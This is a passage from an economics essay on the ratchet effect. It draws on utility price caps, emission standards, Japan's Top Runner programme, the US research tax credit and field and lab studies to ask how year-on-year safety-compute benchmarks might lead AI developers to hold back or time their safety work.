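Rapid change can also give a firm less reason to hide a good result. The result can hurt the firm only if it helps the regulator predict next year's costs. Laffont and Tirole checked that their argument holds when costs are almost the same from one year to the next, but the costs of safety work may not be that stable. If a new generation of models needs different tests and monitoring, a developer's 9% this year may be a poor guide to what 9% would cost it next year. Some cost advantages surely do last, such as those from a well-built monitoring system or a team that has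 worked together for years. How much a developer has to hide depends on how much of its cost advantage lasts.

A regulator may not need full commitment. Laffont and Tirole mention work by David Baron and David Besanko in which the regulator promises only to treat a firm fairly if it stays, and firms can then reveal their costs in the first year. A promise to leave a firm some of its gains is easier to keep than a promise not to look at its results.

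### Price caps and the five-year review

Britain used a compromise of this sort to regulate its utilities. In 1984 the government privatised BT, the national telephone company, under a price cap, and later used the same method for gas, airports, water and electricity. The cap lets a company's average price rise each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage. If the company cuts its costs faster than that, it keeps the difference until the next review, typically five years later. The regulator then examines the company's costs and sets a new cap, which passes much of the saving on to customers.

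The review brings back the ratchet effect. *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018), by the British economics consultancy Oxera, describes two forms of this danger. A company may invest too little in cost-cutting technology because it expects the regulator to renegotiate once the lower costs are visible. A regulator that uses short contracts may also be tempted to build every saving into the next contract, which leads the company to hide what it can do.

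The first fear came true in 1995, when the electricity regulator announced that he would reopen price caps he had set only months before. One of the companies, Northern Electric, had fought off a takeover by offering its shareholders far more money than the caps had seemed to allow.

Even if a regulator never reopens a cap early, companies have a reason to delay some savings until the next cap begins. Suppose a company keeps a saving of £1 million a year until the next review and then loses it entirely. At a discount rate of 10%, the saving is worth £4.2 million if the company makes it in the first year of a five-year cap, but only £1 million in the last. A company that discovers the saving in the last year can raise its value to £3.8 million by waiting twelve months to make it. Waiting for the next cap is more profitable from the third year onwards.

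It is harder to tell whether British companies really time their savings this way. If costs fall sharply just after a review, the companies may have been delaying improvements, but a tough new cap could also have forced them to make cuts. Regulators took the incentive seriously enough to add carry-over rules, which let a company keep each saving for a set number of years, regardless of when it makes the saving.

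A five-year review of AI developers' minimum safety share would create the same calendar, as long as the regulator also rewarded developers for exceeding the minimum. That condition matters less for utilities, because a water company that cuts its costs keeps the savings without any official having to notice. Extra safety work mostly costs a developer money, so the reward that a long gap between reviews protects has to come from someone else.

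### Standards that follow what industry can do

Environmental regulators often set a standard before anyone knows how to meet it cheaply, hoping that firms will find a way. If firms don't, the regulator is under pressure to relax the standard, because enforcing it would cost more than it is worth. A firm that understands this can protect itself from the strict standard by not inventing a cheap way to meet it.

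Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed this by modelling the car industry as a single decision-maker that chooses how much to spend on research. It faces a regulator who cannot commit and doesn't know how much the industry could invent. In the model, the industry invests too little in research.

The history of American car emission limits fits the theory well. Amano and Ohashi (2018) recount in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* how carmakers insisted that meeting the limits of the 1970 Clean Air Act "would simply not be possible". The Environmental Protection Agency agreed to extend the deadlines, and two months later a major manufacturer announced that it could meet the new standards. The Justice Department had already accused the manufacturers of conspiring to restrain competition in the development of pollution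 controls, in a case that ended in a consent decree. Yao's assumption that the industry acted as one is therefore more realistic than it looks.

But carmakers compete, and competition can reverse the incentive. If one company finds a cheap way to meet a tough standard and its rivals haven't, it may want the regulator to impose that standard on everyone. Its rivals' costs would rise much more than its own, and it would win their customers.

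*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) combines both incentives in one model. The regulator announces a standard, firms invest in ways to comply, the regulator revises the standard based on what they invented, and the firms compete for customers. Puller solved the model numerically for a monopoly and for two identical competitors.

| | Share of pollution per unit removed | Innovation (model units) | Share of possible welfare gain |
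|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, regulator commits | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, no commitment | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator commits | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, no commitment | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

If the regulator cannot commit to a fixed standard, the monopolist invents nothing. The competitors still invent nearly as much as they would with commitment, because a firm that held back would risk its rival inventing something and prompting the regulator to raise the standard. When one firm's compliance costs are moderately higher than the other's, the firm with lower costs can even innovate more than it would with commitment, because it has a chance to push its rival out of the market.

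These results come from numerical examples, and Puller doesn't present them as general. They also weaken quickly when firms can copy each other. In the two-firm case without commitment, both firms stop innovating once four fifths of each firm's invention leaks to the other.

Puller's real cases show that companies do use innovation to influence regulation. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, supported international limits on those chemicals, and planned to start its own phase-out a year early. Unocal gave California's air regulator research on cleaner petrol in 1991 but did not disclose its pending patents. The state's new standard overlapped with those patents, and courts later let Unocal charge infringing refiners 5.75 cents a gallon. All three cases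 involved innovation and tighter rules, but only Whirlpool and DuPont did anything regulators might want to encourage.

In a related model, a stricter pollution standard becomes more likely as more firms become able to meet it. *Considering how many firms can meet pollutant standards can spur green tech* (2020) reports that such a rule can promote new green technology more effectively than one that ignores how many firms can comply.

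### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's Top Runner programme, which dates from 1998, bases each standard on the most energy-efficient product on the market when officials set it. Broadly, every manufacturer must match that product's efficiency by a later target year. A company that releases the most efficient television before the cut-off date therefore raises the minimum for itself and all its rivals.

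Amano and Ohashi studied the television efficiency standards that officials settled around February 2009 and enforced from April 2012. They used sales data on 854 models and focused on six Japanese manufacturers that together sold 97% of the sets. The efficiency of the best new models jumped just after the cut-off. By 2011, the average new model scored 140, where 100 meets the standard, and used 52% less electricity than the average new model of 2008.

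A ministry could see those figures as a great success. They also fit an industry that held back its best designs until February 2009 and so got an easy standard. Or the technology may just have been improving fast, as it was in flat screens generally.

The jump appeared among full high-definition sets but not among simpler ones. This matches the theory's prediction, because manufacturers' costs were more alike for full high-definition sets, so no firm had much to gain from burdening the others. To separate the motives, Amano and Ohashi estimated a model of demand, costs and product choice, and simulated what manufacturers would have released under different incentives. They found that manufacturers commonly held back, but saw no sign that any of them wanted a tighter standard to hurt its rivals, even in product groups where costs differed.

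The simulations make strong assumptions, including that the regulator doesn't affect the pace at which technology improves, and that a firm expects the best product so far to set the final standard. Holding back may also do less damage than it seems to. In a theoretical model of Top Runner with two firms, Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015) found that both sell less efficient products before officials set the standard and more efficient ones afterwards. Consumers gain from stronger price competition, but total energy use over the two periods is the same as without the programme, so it would still fail a regulator whose aim was to save energy.

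### Would AI developers want tougher rules for their rivals?

Under a pure year-on-year benchmark, a developer that improves raises only its own minimum, so the rivalry motive does not arise. Puller's reply applies only when one developer's achievement tightens the rule for others, as it would under a Top Runner standard for AI safety.

Suppose there were such a standard for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI has put the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. A developer that could monitor equally well for 5% might welcome a regulator requiring that quality of monitoring from everyone, because rivals at 20% would use 15 more units of compute than it does for every 100 units of work they monitored. That developer would have a reason to reveal early what it can do.

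An innovator's advantage from a strict rule lasts only while rivals can't copy its method. Safety researchers often publish their techniques, which is good for safety but shortens that advantage. The rule also has to cover the innovator's main competitors. An American standard that didn't apply to Chinese developers would raise the innovator's costs but not those of its Chinese rivals. If the leading developers agreed on what to tell officials is feasible, Yao's model of an industry that acts as one would apply again.

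A safety share also differs from an invention. A developer that raises its share from 6% to 9% shows that it can spare the compute, which is what a regulator that can't commit to its future requirements wants to know. The developer would gain from a 9% minimum for everyone only if its rivals had fewer chips to spare or would lose more by diverting them. A developer with unusually cheap monitoring might therefore campaign for a strict monitoring rule while keeping its own safety share close to last year's.

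## Choosing the baseline, and who is rewarded for what it has already done

A benchmark on the level of safety work rewards developers for past performance, which is one objection to annual benchmarks. A benchmark on growth has the opposite fault, because it penalises developers that invested early.

### One lab at 4% and another at 12%

Suppose one lab raises the share of its research compute used for safety from 2% to 4%, while another stays at 12%, where it has been for years. A level benchmark might pay each lab $1 million for every percentage point of its current share, whatever its history. The first lab would get $4 million and the second $12 million. Of that $16 million, $14 million would pay for safety work that the labs were already doing when the scheme began.

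Suppose one lab raises the share it devotes to safety from 2% to 4%, while a second stays at 12%. A growth benchmark that paid $1 million for each percentage point of increase would give the first lab $2 million and the second nothing, although the second still devotes three times as large a share to safety. The second lab may also find it harder to improve. If the total cost of safety work rises with the square of the share, going from 12% to 14% costs more than four times as much as going from 2% to 4%. A benchmark based on percentage growth would put the second lab at an even greater disadvantage, since it would have to reach 24% to match the first lab's growth.

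Paying the second lab for its 12% is a waste only if the lab would have stayed at 12% anyway. If it would otherwise have fallen to 8%, the level benchmark preserves four percentage points of safety work that a scheme that pays only for increases would lose.

Governments like growth benchmarks because they are cheap. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a study by the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of a company that would spend $1,000 on research without any subsidy and $1,100 with one. A 20% subsidy on all its research costs the government $220. A 20% subsidy on spending above $1,000 costs $20, and the company has just as much reason to spend the extra $100. But nobody knows what a company would have spent without the subsidy, so the government has to estimate it, usually from the company's past spending.

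### The 1981 research credit

The United States has been making such estimates since 1981, when Congress created a tax credit for company research. Under the original terms, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), a company could subtract from its tax bill 25% of any research spending above its baseline, which was its average research spending over the previous three years.

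An extra dollar of research therefore earned the company 25 cents at once. It also raised the three-year average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which cost the company 8.3 cents of credit each time. At a discount rate of 10%, the lasting value of the credit was

25 − (25/3) × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³) = 25 − 20.7 = 4.3 cents

A subsidy that Congress advertised as 25% was worth 4.3%. Without discounting, it would have been worth nothing, as in Weitzman's model. The three-year average helped a little by delaying the losses; with the previous year alone as the baseline, the credit would have been worth 2.3%.

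Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, calculated the credit's effective rate for about 1,000 American manufacturers a year. The yearly average was between 3.0% and 5.1% from 1981 to 1985, and the mean of those five averages is 4.3%. The close match is partly luck, because the rate varied widely from firm to firm.

The effective credit rate was negative for some firms. A firm that was spending less than its baseline earned nothing from an extra dollar of research, but the dollar still raised its later baselines and could cost it 20.7 cents. By law, the baseline could never be less than half of current spending, so a firm that had more than doubled its research earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar and could lose more than that once its growth slowed. Hall found negative rates at 18% of firms in 1981 and 31% in 1989, though these firms never did more than about 14% of the research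 in the sample.

The economists Eisner, Albert and Sullivan had warned of this in a 1984 article on whether the new credit was an incentive or a disincentive. According to Hall, they studied 592 firms that did about 80% of private industrial research. In 1981, 15% of their sample could not use the credit, and in 1982, 35% could not. A firm with no tax to pay might get nothing for its extra research that year and still face higher baselines once it was profitable. They found no reliable evidence that the credit had increased total research spending.

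They had data only up to 1982. With data up to 1991, Hall found that a 1% fall in the after-tax price of research led firms to do roughly 1% more of it in the short run, with a somewhat weaker response in the early years. On that estimate, the credit brought in more research than it cost in lost tax. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that the credit added only $1 billion to $2.5 billion of research from 1981 to 1985, for $7 billion in lost tax, but it assumed that firms respond at most half as strongly as Hall later estimated. Whichever estimate is right, the credit's rules removed most of the incentive that firms could have responded to.

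The 1981 credit also had a loophole, because it paid companies for years above the baseline but charged them nothing for years below it. A company that spent a steady $100 million a year got no credit, while one that alternated between $80 million and $120 million could collect $6.7 million every second year for the same total research spending. Few companies would have found this worthwhile, since at least half of a typical research budget goes to scientists and engineers, who are expensive to keep dismissing and rehiring. An AI developer can move chips between safety and capability work much more easily, so a one-sided benchmark on compute would be easier to exploit this way than the research credit was.

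### A fixed baseline, and how it went out of date

GAO's 1989 report advised replacing the moving average with a fixed baseline that would grow with the national economy. That year Congress made a similar change to the credit, whose rate had by then fallen to 20%. It tied the baseline to each company's own ratio of research to sales between 1984 and 1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. After that, extra research raised a company's later baselines only if it led to higher sales.

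The negative rates disappeared, and the average effective rate in Hall's sample rose from 2.2% in 1989 to 7.7% in 1990. But the share of firms below their baseline also rose, from 25% to 38%. These firms had no incentive to do a little more research, because they would still have been below the baseline.

Many of the firms that got no research tax credit had done a lot of research in the 1980s. In *Fixing the Research Credit*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Kenneth Whang gives the example of a firm that spent 5% of its sales on research in the baseline years and now spends $12 million on sales averaging $200 million. Its baseline is $10 million, so it gets a credit of $400,000. A firm with the same sales and research today that had spent 6% in the 1980s would have a baseline of $12 million and get nothing. Some firms had a high ratio of research to sales only because their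 sales had dipped in those years. In 1996 Congress gave firms that had lost out an alternative credit that didn't depend on their history, but it was worth less than 3 cents per extra dollar of research.

A fixed baseline also goes out of date. By 2005, research spending at most companies had grown so much faster than their 1980s baselines that the minimum baseline, half of current spending, applied instead. GAO's 2009 study found that this was the case for 71% of all claimants. For these companies, the credit becomes a flat 10% subsidy on all research, because it covers 20% of the half above the baseline. Companies on the minimum had half as much incentive to do more research as those whose baseline still worked as Congress intended, yet they received over one and a half times as much credit relative to their spending.

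In 2006 Congress added a simplified credit with a moving baseline. *Internal Revenue Code § 41* now sets the credit at 14% of research spending above half the average of the previous three years. Because only half the average counts, an extra dollar of research raises each of the next three baselines by a sixth of a dollar instead of a third. By the same calculation as before, that dollar adds 14 cents to this year's credit and reduces later credits by 5.8 cents after discounting, for a net gain of 8.2 cents. The Congressional Research Service uses a lower discount rate and puts the gain at about 8 cents.

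Companies can still choose between the simplified credit and the 20% credit with its 1980s baseline. The table compares the designs but omits an offset against companies' other research deductions that makes the later credits less generous.

| Credit | Lasting value of an extra dollar of research, at r = 10% | Yearly credit for a company that spends a steady $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1981: 25% above the three-year average | 4.3 cents | $0 |
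| 1989: 20% above a fixed baseline, if the baseline is accurate | 20 cents | $0 |
| 1989: 20% above a fixed baseline, once the minimum applies | 10 cents | $10 million |
| Simplified: 14% above half the three-year average | 8.2 cents | $7 million |

The 1981 design paid nothing for research that companies were already doing, but it paid very little for new research. The simplified credit pays almost twice as much for new research, but it also pays for research that companies were already doing. A fixed baseline would work better than either if it were accurate, but the one used for the 20% credit didn't stay accurate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the minimum baseline now applies to 98% of corporations that use that credit. The agency concludes that the credit targets additional research no better than a flat subsidy of about 8% would.

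For AI developers, a fixed baseline could go out of date much sooner. A safety share measured in 2026 comes from a company where people still led most of the research. If AI agents lead most of it by 2028, the 2026 share may be a poor estimate of what the developer would do without a scheme.

### Free permits for past emissions

Regulators face the same choice of baseline in emissions trading, where they want the figure to fall. A government limits total emissions and issues permits that firms can buy and sell. It often gives many of the permits away in proportion to firms' past emissions, which is called grandfathering.

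If a government allocates free emissions permits using a fixed baseline from years before the scheme began, the heaviest polluters get the most permits. This rewards them for past pollution, but it does not weaken their incentive to cut emissions now. At a permit price of $50 per tonne, a firm that emits one tonne less can sell a permit for $50, however many permits it got for free.

Now suppose the government updates the baseline every year and gives each firm 0.8 free permits for every tonne it emitted the year before. A firm that emits one tonne less still saves $50 this year, but next year it gets 0.8 fewer permits, a loss worth $36 today. The ratchet effect therefore reduces its gain from the cut to $14.

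Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, analysed the problem in a two-period model while the European Union was preparing its own scheme. They found that when a small trading system takes its permit price from a larger market, the ideal allocation in the second period must not depend on what each firm did in the first.

They found, however, that an updated baseline can be fully efficient in a closed system, where the firms' own demand sets the permit price. If every firm knows that emitting a tonne today will bring it 0.8 permits next year, they will all pay more for a permit today. The price rises until cutting a tonne is as worthwhile as it was before, and the limit on total emissions still holds. For this to work, permits must be allocated in proportion to past emissions, at the same rate for every firm, and the allocation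 cannot depend on past output. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, adds that updating makes surprisingly little difference to firms' decisions to enter or leave the market.

A regulator could copy this for training compute by capping the total and letting developers trade permits. An updated baseline might then do little harm to efficiency, although the developers that had used the most compute would still get the most free permits. The permit price can correct the incentive only because the total is fixed and firms can trade. A rule that capped each developer at its own previous year's compute, without trading, would lack this correction. So would a year-on-year benchmark on the safety share, since no law fixes the total amount of safety work and developers have no permits to trade.

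### Announcing the baseline year in advance

Companies could do little to lower their research baselines for 1984 to 1988, because those years were over, or nearly so, when Congress chose them. A start-up's baseline, by contrast, eventually depends on research it has yet to do. The tax code sets the baseline at 3% of sales for a new company's first five years of research, then phases in the company's own ratio. From the eleventh year, it uses the ratio from five years that the company picks from its fifth to its tenth. A start-up that does a lot of research in that period can end up with a permanently high baseline, according to the article in Issues in Science and Technology. Because the company can foresee this, it has a reason to hold back on research.

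Every AI developer would be in the start-up's position if a regulator announced a baseline year in advance. Suppose the regulator says in 2027 that it will measure each developer's safety share in 2028 and then, from 2029 to 2033, pay b a year for each point above that figure. There is no ratchet effect from 2029, because the developer can no longer change its baseline. But each point it cuts in 2028 is worth b a year for the next five years, or 3.8b in 2028 money at a discount rate of 10%. That is nearly four times the incentive that produced 5 extra points under the fixed benchmark in the earlier example.

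A developer gains even more by postponing a project than by cancelling it. If it moves a one-point safety project from 2028 to 2029, it lowers its baseline for five years and also gets credit for the project when it runs, for a total gain of 4.7b. A developer worried about its reputation could hardly cancel its safety research for a year, but it could postpone a project, because outsiders would find it hard to tell a strategic delay from an ordinary one.

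The developer might be able to lower its safety share without delaying any safety work. Scheduling a large batch of capability experiments for the baseline period would raise the total, and this is easier to do when the period is short. Anthropic's 6% came from a single week, and if a regulator announced a baseline week in advance, a developer could prepare for it with a few schedule changes. An average over several years would be much harder to influence.

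The baseline also depends on how work is classified. Anthropic counts mixed work as capability, which is cautious in a published estimate but would favor the company in a baseline by lowering its starting figure. If it later split such work evenly, it would appear to have improved. The tax code guards against this by requiring companies to count research in the baseline years by the same rules as in the current year. This depends on old records, and GAO's 2009 study found that many businesses no longer had adequate ones from the 1980s. A regulator of AI developers would have to require them to keep detailed logs of compute use from the start.

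Choosing a past year as the baseline prevents most of this, as long as developers did not expect the scheme. If they expect a future benchmark on growth, they have a reason to keep their safety shares low, and to avoid publishing them, before any regulator names a baseline year. A regulator looking for a past baseline would naturally turn to figures that developers had already published. A developer that had reported a high share would be held to it, while one that had reported nothing could help to reconstruct its own baseline.

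## Evidence that people and firms hold back

People and firms can have a reason to hold back and still not do it. Holding back is hard to detect because an investigator can count what a factory or sales team produced but has to estimate what it could have produced. Studies of the ratchet effect differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

### Soviet factories and American workshops

Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet factories drew on interviews with emigrants who had worked in them. The emigrants described managers who went slightly over the plan to earn a bonus and stopped there because they expected planners to build any large excess into the next plan. The interviews can't show how much output was lost this way. Managers had another reason to keep some capacity in reserve, because materials often arrived late and a factory with slack could still meet its plan after a bad month.

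American workers on piece rates, who earned a set sum for each part they made, gave much the same explanation. The sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s and kept a record of his own output. In a 1952 article he described operators who held their earnings to about $1.25 an hour on well-paid jobs, for fear that management would cut the rate if they earned more. They also worked slowly on badly paid jobs, because even hard work would barely have beaten the hourly wage the company guaranteed. Only the restraint on well-paid jobs is a ratchet effect, so adding up all the idle hours would overstate it.

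Charness and colleagues quote a tyre plant worker whom Stanley Mathewson interviewed for a 1931 book. Workers in one department had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. After that one cut, the workers took care not to earn more than $7, even though nobody had told them a formula for how the company set rates.

These accounts describe the same motive, and they come from people with no theory to defend. But they include no comparison group and almost no numbers.

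### Budgets and sales targets

Company records allow better comparisons. *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting* (Leone and Rock, 2002) found that budgets rise more after a good year than they fall after a bad one. A manager with such a budget can lose more from the higher targets that follow a good year than they gained from the year itself, and a benchmark that never falls can have the same effect.

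Suppose the budget rises by a fraction λ of any over-performance but falls by only a smaller fraction μ of any shortfall. A manager who normally just meets the budget but beats it by one unit for a single year earns an extra b that year and loses bλ/(r+μ) in later years, discounted at rate r. With λ = 0.6, μ = 0.2 and r = 10%, the loss is 2b.

Leone and Rock also studied managers' discretionary accruals, which are accounting judgements that move profit between years without changing what the business does. A manager who fears a higher budget can use them to record some of this year's profit next year. Low reported profit in a good year is therefore poor evidence that anyone worked less.

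Sales are harder to shift through accounting. Bouwens and Kroos, in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, studied retail store managers whose annual sales targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who had sold well in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, and those who slowed down were more likely to beat the next year's target. Both findings fit the theory, but chance could produce similar results. A store with three lucky quarters will probably have a more ordinary fourth, and weak sales late in the year lower the next target whether or not the manager planned it.

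The largest estimate comes from the Chilean drinks company that Bojilov and colleagues studied. After the company restructured its salesforce, salespeople sold 19% more on average when their goals became one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) less responsive to past sales. A restructuring can change other things that affect sales, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated these from the change in goals.

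How much employees hold back depends heavily on whether they trust the person who sets their target. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes Bol and Lill's research on bank managers. When trust between manager and supervisor was low, 60% of the gap between result and target carried over into the next target, compared with 27% when trust was high. Managers in low-trust relationships who had already met their target for the year let their performance slip to 87% of the previous quarter's.

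In Weitzman's formula, at a discount rate of 10%, an adjustment rate of 0.6 leaves 14% of the original incentive and a rate of 0.27 leaves 27%. Trust nearly doubles the remaining incentive, but almost three quarters of the original is still lost. If high-trust managers work steadily anyway, they presumably expect their supervisors to be more lenient than the average rate implies, or they care about more than the bonus.

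Some companies avoid the problem by setting easier targets for their best managers. Van der Stede disputes the common belief that companies always raise the target after a good year in *Managers with a history of good results get more flexible performance targets*. The underlying research, which he published with Raffi Indjejikian and colleagues in 2014, used a survey of pay practices at 666 companies and business units. Managers who had beaten their 2008 target were 22% more likely than those who had missed it to meet their 2009 earnings target. That advantage should have disappeared if companies had raised each target to the full level the manager had shown was possible. The financial crisis complicates the comparison, because businesses that did well in 2008 may simply have been in industries it spared. But the result agrees with the survey findings of Matejka and colleagues.

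A company that behaves this way has made a kind of commitment without a contract, but the restraint is fragile. *Target Setting in Hierarchies* (Bouwens 2023) found that, in an organisation with three layers of staff, middle managers under more pressure to perform raised their employees' targets more in response to past results. An official whose minister wants visible progress on AI safety by the spring is under similar pressure.

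### North Carolina's schools

The most careful field study compares schools that faced stronger and weaker ratchets under the same rules. From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of any school whose pupils met a test-score target. The target for each grade was roughly those pupils' average score from the previous year, multiplied by a fixed number. If a school taught its fifth-graders (aged about ten) unusually well, their sixth-grade target went up.

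*The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2015) compares schools that ended at grade five with schools that ran to grade eight. When high scores raised the next year's target, schools that ran to grade eight had to meet it themselves, while students leaving a school after grade five took the higher target to another school. If the ratchet matters, scores should have risen more in the schools that ended at grade five, and the gap should have been widest in grade five.

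Macartney used test scores from 1994 to 2005, covering about 849 schools that ended at grade five and 97 that ended at grade eight. The table gives the average gains after the bonus scheme began, adjusted for differences between pupils, schools and teachers.

| | Gain in schools ending at grade five | Gain in schools ending at grade eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade five | 8.77 points | 7.31 points | 1.46 points |
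| Grade four | 7.52 points | 7.05 points | 0.47 points |

In Macartney's preferred estimate, the gap widened by 0.99 points from grade four to grade five, or 5.9% of a standard deviation in grade-five scores. Subtracting the grade-four gap removes anything that affected both grades equally, such as better-off families moving into one kind of school. The effect is not trivial compared with the 8% to 15% of a standard deviation in scores that earlier research attributes to teachers.

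Few schools ran to grade eight, and nearly all of them were in small towns or the countryside. The estimate held up when Macartney looked only at rural schools, and it rose to 1.66 points among schools that kept the same range of grades throughout. A second comparison, with schools that ended at grade six, gave a similar result in the full sample. Among schools that kept the same grades, only 36 ended at grade six, and the estimate from this second comparison was too imprecise to rule out zero.

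Macartney also found that teachers who had stayed in the same grade since the reform accounted for half of the gap, which suggests that they varied their effort. Teachers who had changed grades accounted for the other half, so some of it probably reflects principals moving strong teachers to the grade where a good result would do the least to raise later targets. An AI developer could similarly assign its best safety researchers to work that the benchmark doesn't measure.

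The ratchet in these schools was also partly self-correcting, because a child who learns more in grade five knows more in grade six, which helps the school meet the higher target. In Macartney's model, teachers hold back only because the target rises by more than the child's lasting gain. A benchmark on the safety share of compute has no such offset. A developer that gave 9% of its research compute to safety this year has to set aside that compute again next year, and the tools it built don't count towards the share. In this respect, the evidence from schools probably understates the ratchet effect that a safety share would produce.

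### Experiments

In laboratory experiments, researchers can assign each participant a known ability, so they know when someone is holding back. But the stakes are small, and the sessions last only an hour or two.

Charness and colleagues ran their experiment with 159 people in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, and others played able workers who rented it for one week and then for two more. A computer played the less able workers. Able workers earned 35 units in the first week if they produced a lot and 22.5 if they produced little. The firm saw this output before setting the rent for the last two weeks, when an able worker could earn 70 units at the low rent but only 34 at the high one. Able workers who hid their ability and got the low rent therefore earned 92.5 in total, while those who showed it and got the high rent earned 69.

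In the version without competition, able workers produced high output 93% of the time when the game ended after the first week, but only 38% of the time when they had to face the same firm again. They were right to be wary, because firms that saw high output charged the high rent in 92% of cases.

The researchers then gave each worker two firms to choose between, and able workers produced a lot all 180 times. A firm that charged the high rent was likely to lose its worker to the other firm. More surprisingly, the ratchet effect also nearly vanished when each firm had two workers to choose between. Firms still charged the high rent after high output, but a worker who had held back couldn't be sure of getting the low rent, because the firm might choose the other worker. Able workers produced a lot 88% of the time. Each version had only three sessions, but the difference was large. Able workers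 chose low output more than half the time in every session without competition, and at most 27% of the time in any session with it.

People need time to learn this kind of strategy. In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and factory managers play a game between firms and central planners. Productive firms only gradually learned to imitate unproductive ones, and some never did. Multiplying the payments by five made participants more strategic from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and factories, rather than abstractly, also made the managers more strategic but had little effect on students. In an earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most participants revealed their ability at once, and those playing the employer often failed to take advantage of it. Charness and colleagues suspect that Chaudhuri's game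 was too complicated and abstract.

In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) had participants do actual work instead of choosing between high and low output. The participants, in Texas, filled and sealed envelopes for a university alumni appeal during two ten-minute periods. A comparison group earned 20 cents an envelope throughout and averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second. Another group also started at 20 cents, but the rate fell to 10 cents in the second period for anyone who had completed more than 29 envelopes in the first. Under this rule, a worker of average speed would earn about $11.40 by working at full speed in both periods and about $14.70 by stopping at 29 in the first. Many participants in this group held back.

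The effect almost disappeared when the pay cut depended on the group. Workers sat in groups of seven, and everyone's rate fell if at least four of them passed 29. One person's restraint seldom decided the outcome, so people worked at full speed and left it to others to hold back. When the researchers gave each group three minutes to talk beforehand, the ratchet effect came back. Cardella and Depew also found that people who had held back were less productive in the second period, probably because they had practiced less. A developer that postpones safety projects to protect its benchmark may also become less productive, since its researchers learn less in the meantime.

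Participants in that experiment were told the threshold and the exact pay cut in advance, which made a ratchet effect more likely to appear. Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. Cardella and Depew describe an experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted fewer trees in a trial period when a low count could bring them a higher piece rate later. A developer could do something similar in a baseline year that a regulator had announced in advance. But a 1999 study of American farm contracts by Allen and Lueck found only limited evidence of a ratchet effect.

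The clearest negative result comes from the warehouse workers whose complicated pay scheme hid the ratchet from them. In the experiment reported in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023), the firm randomly assigned 1,294 new employees to a scheme with or without a ratchet. Those with a ratchet worked 0.1% less, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a fully rational worker would have cut effort by at least 5.5%. Workers at the firm did respond to money, since effort had risen by 12.5% when it first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly pay. In a second experiment, lasting ten months, the reduction was still only 1%. The researchers then asked workers to do an online task and describe the best strategy for it. Under the complicated scheme, 19% mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 44% under a simple one.

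### What carries over to AI developers

A formal benchmark on a developer's own safety share would have most of the features that made people hold back in these studies. The target would depend on the developer's own results, and the same regulator would return every year. Cooper and colleagues' result suggests that developers would act strategically sooner if the reward were large. The warehouse workers' behaviour is a poor guide to how developers would respond to a rule this simple.

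Executives could also copy the store managers who slowed down in the last quarter. Suppose a developer needs an average safety share of 6% over the year and has run at 7% for the first three quarters. If its compute is the same in every quarter, it can drop to 3% in the fourth and meet its benchmark exactly. The share can't fall as far if compute is growing rapidly. If compute is quadrupling every year, the last quarter contains 39% of the year's total, and the share can fall only to 4.4%. If a developer finished just above its benchmark year after year, and its safety share fell every fourth quarter, a regulator would have good reason to suspect a ratchet effect.

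AI developers' fierce competition for researchers and customers differs from the competition that removed the ratchet effect for Charness and colleagues. A developer can't easily switch regulators, and California can't replace one developer with another. Rivalry between developers doesn't stop the regulator from using whatever it learns. The experiment would apply better to government contracts, where an agency can choose among several suppliers and one that hides its strengths may not be hired again.

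In Roy's machine shop everyone gained from keeping the rate up, so nobody had a reason to tell management how fast the work could go. At an AI developer, by contrast, safety researchers lose compute when executives hold back, and they are best placed to notice. They can complain, resign or talk to journalists, and the press learned that OpenAI had turned down its superalignment team's requests for compute. Public attention is less useful without such people, because outsiders can't see a developer's spare capacity.

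Regulators may not show the leniency that companies show their best managers either. An employer is lenient with a good manager partly because the manager could leave. A regulator has less reason to worry about this, except where a government fears that AI companies will move their work abroad. Regulators may therefore ratchet harder than employers do, especially if legislators press them for quick results.

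A benchmark based on the whole industry should weaken the effect, as it did among the envelope-fillers, because no developer could do much to hold the standard down by itself. But with only five or so leading developers, each has more influence on the standard than a worker in a large factory. Their executives can also talk to each other without an experimenter arranging it, and competition law forbids only some of those conversations.

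Developers do much of their safety work for their own reasons, which should weaken the ratchet more than anything else. Salespeople and piece-rate workers, by contrast, hold back on work they do largely for the pay. A developer monitors its AI agents partly because an agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business, and no plausible benchmark reward would be worth letting that happen. Fewer customers are waiting for long-term research on controlling much more capable systems, and a developer can postpone it for a year without anything visibly going wrong. If a year-on-year benchmark caused developers to hold back, they would probably hold back on that research.

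## Expectations that rise or fall without a formal target

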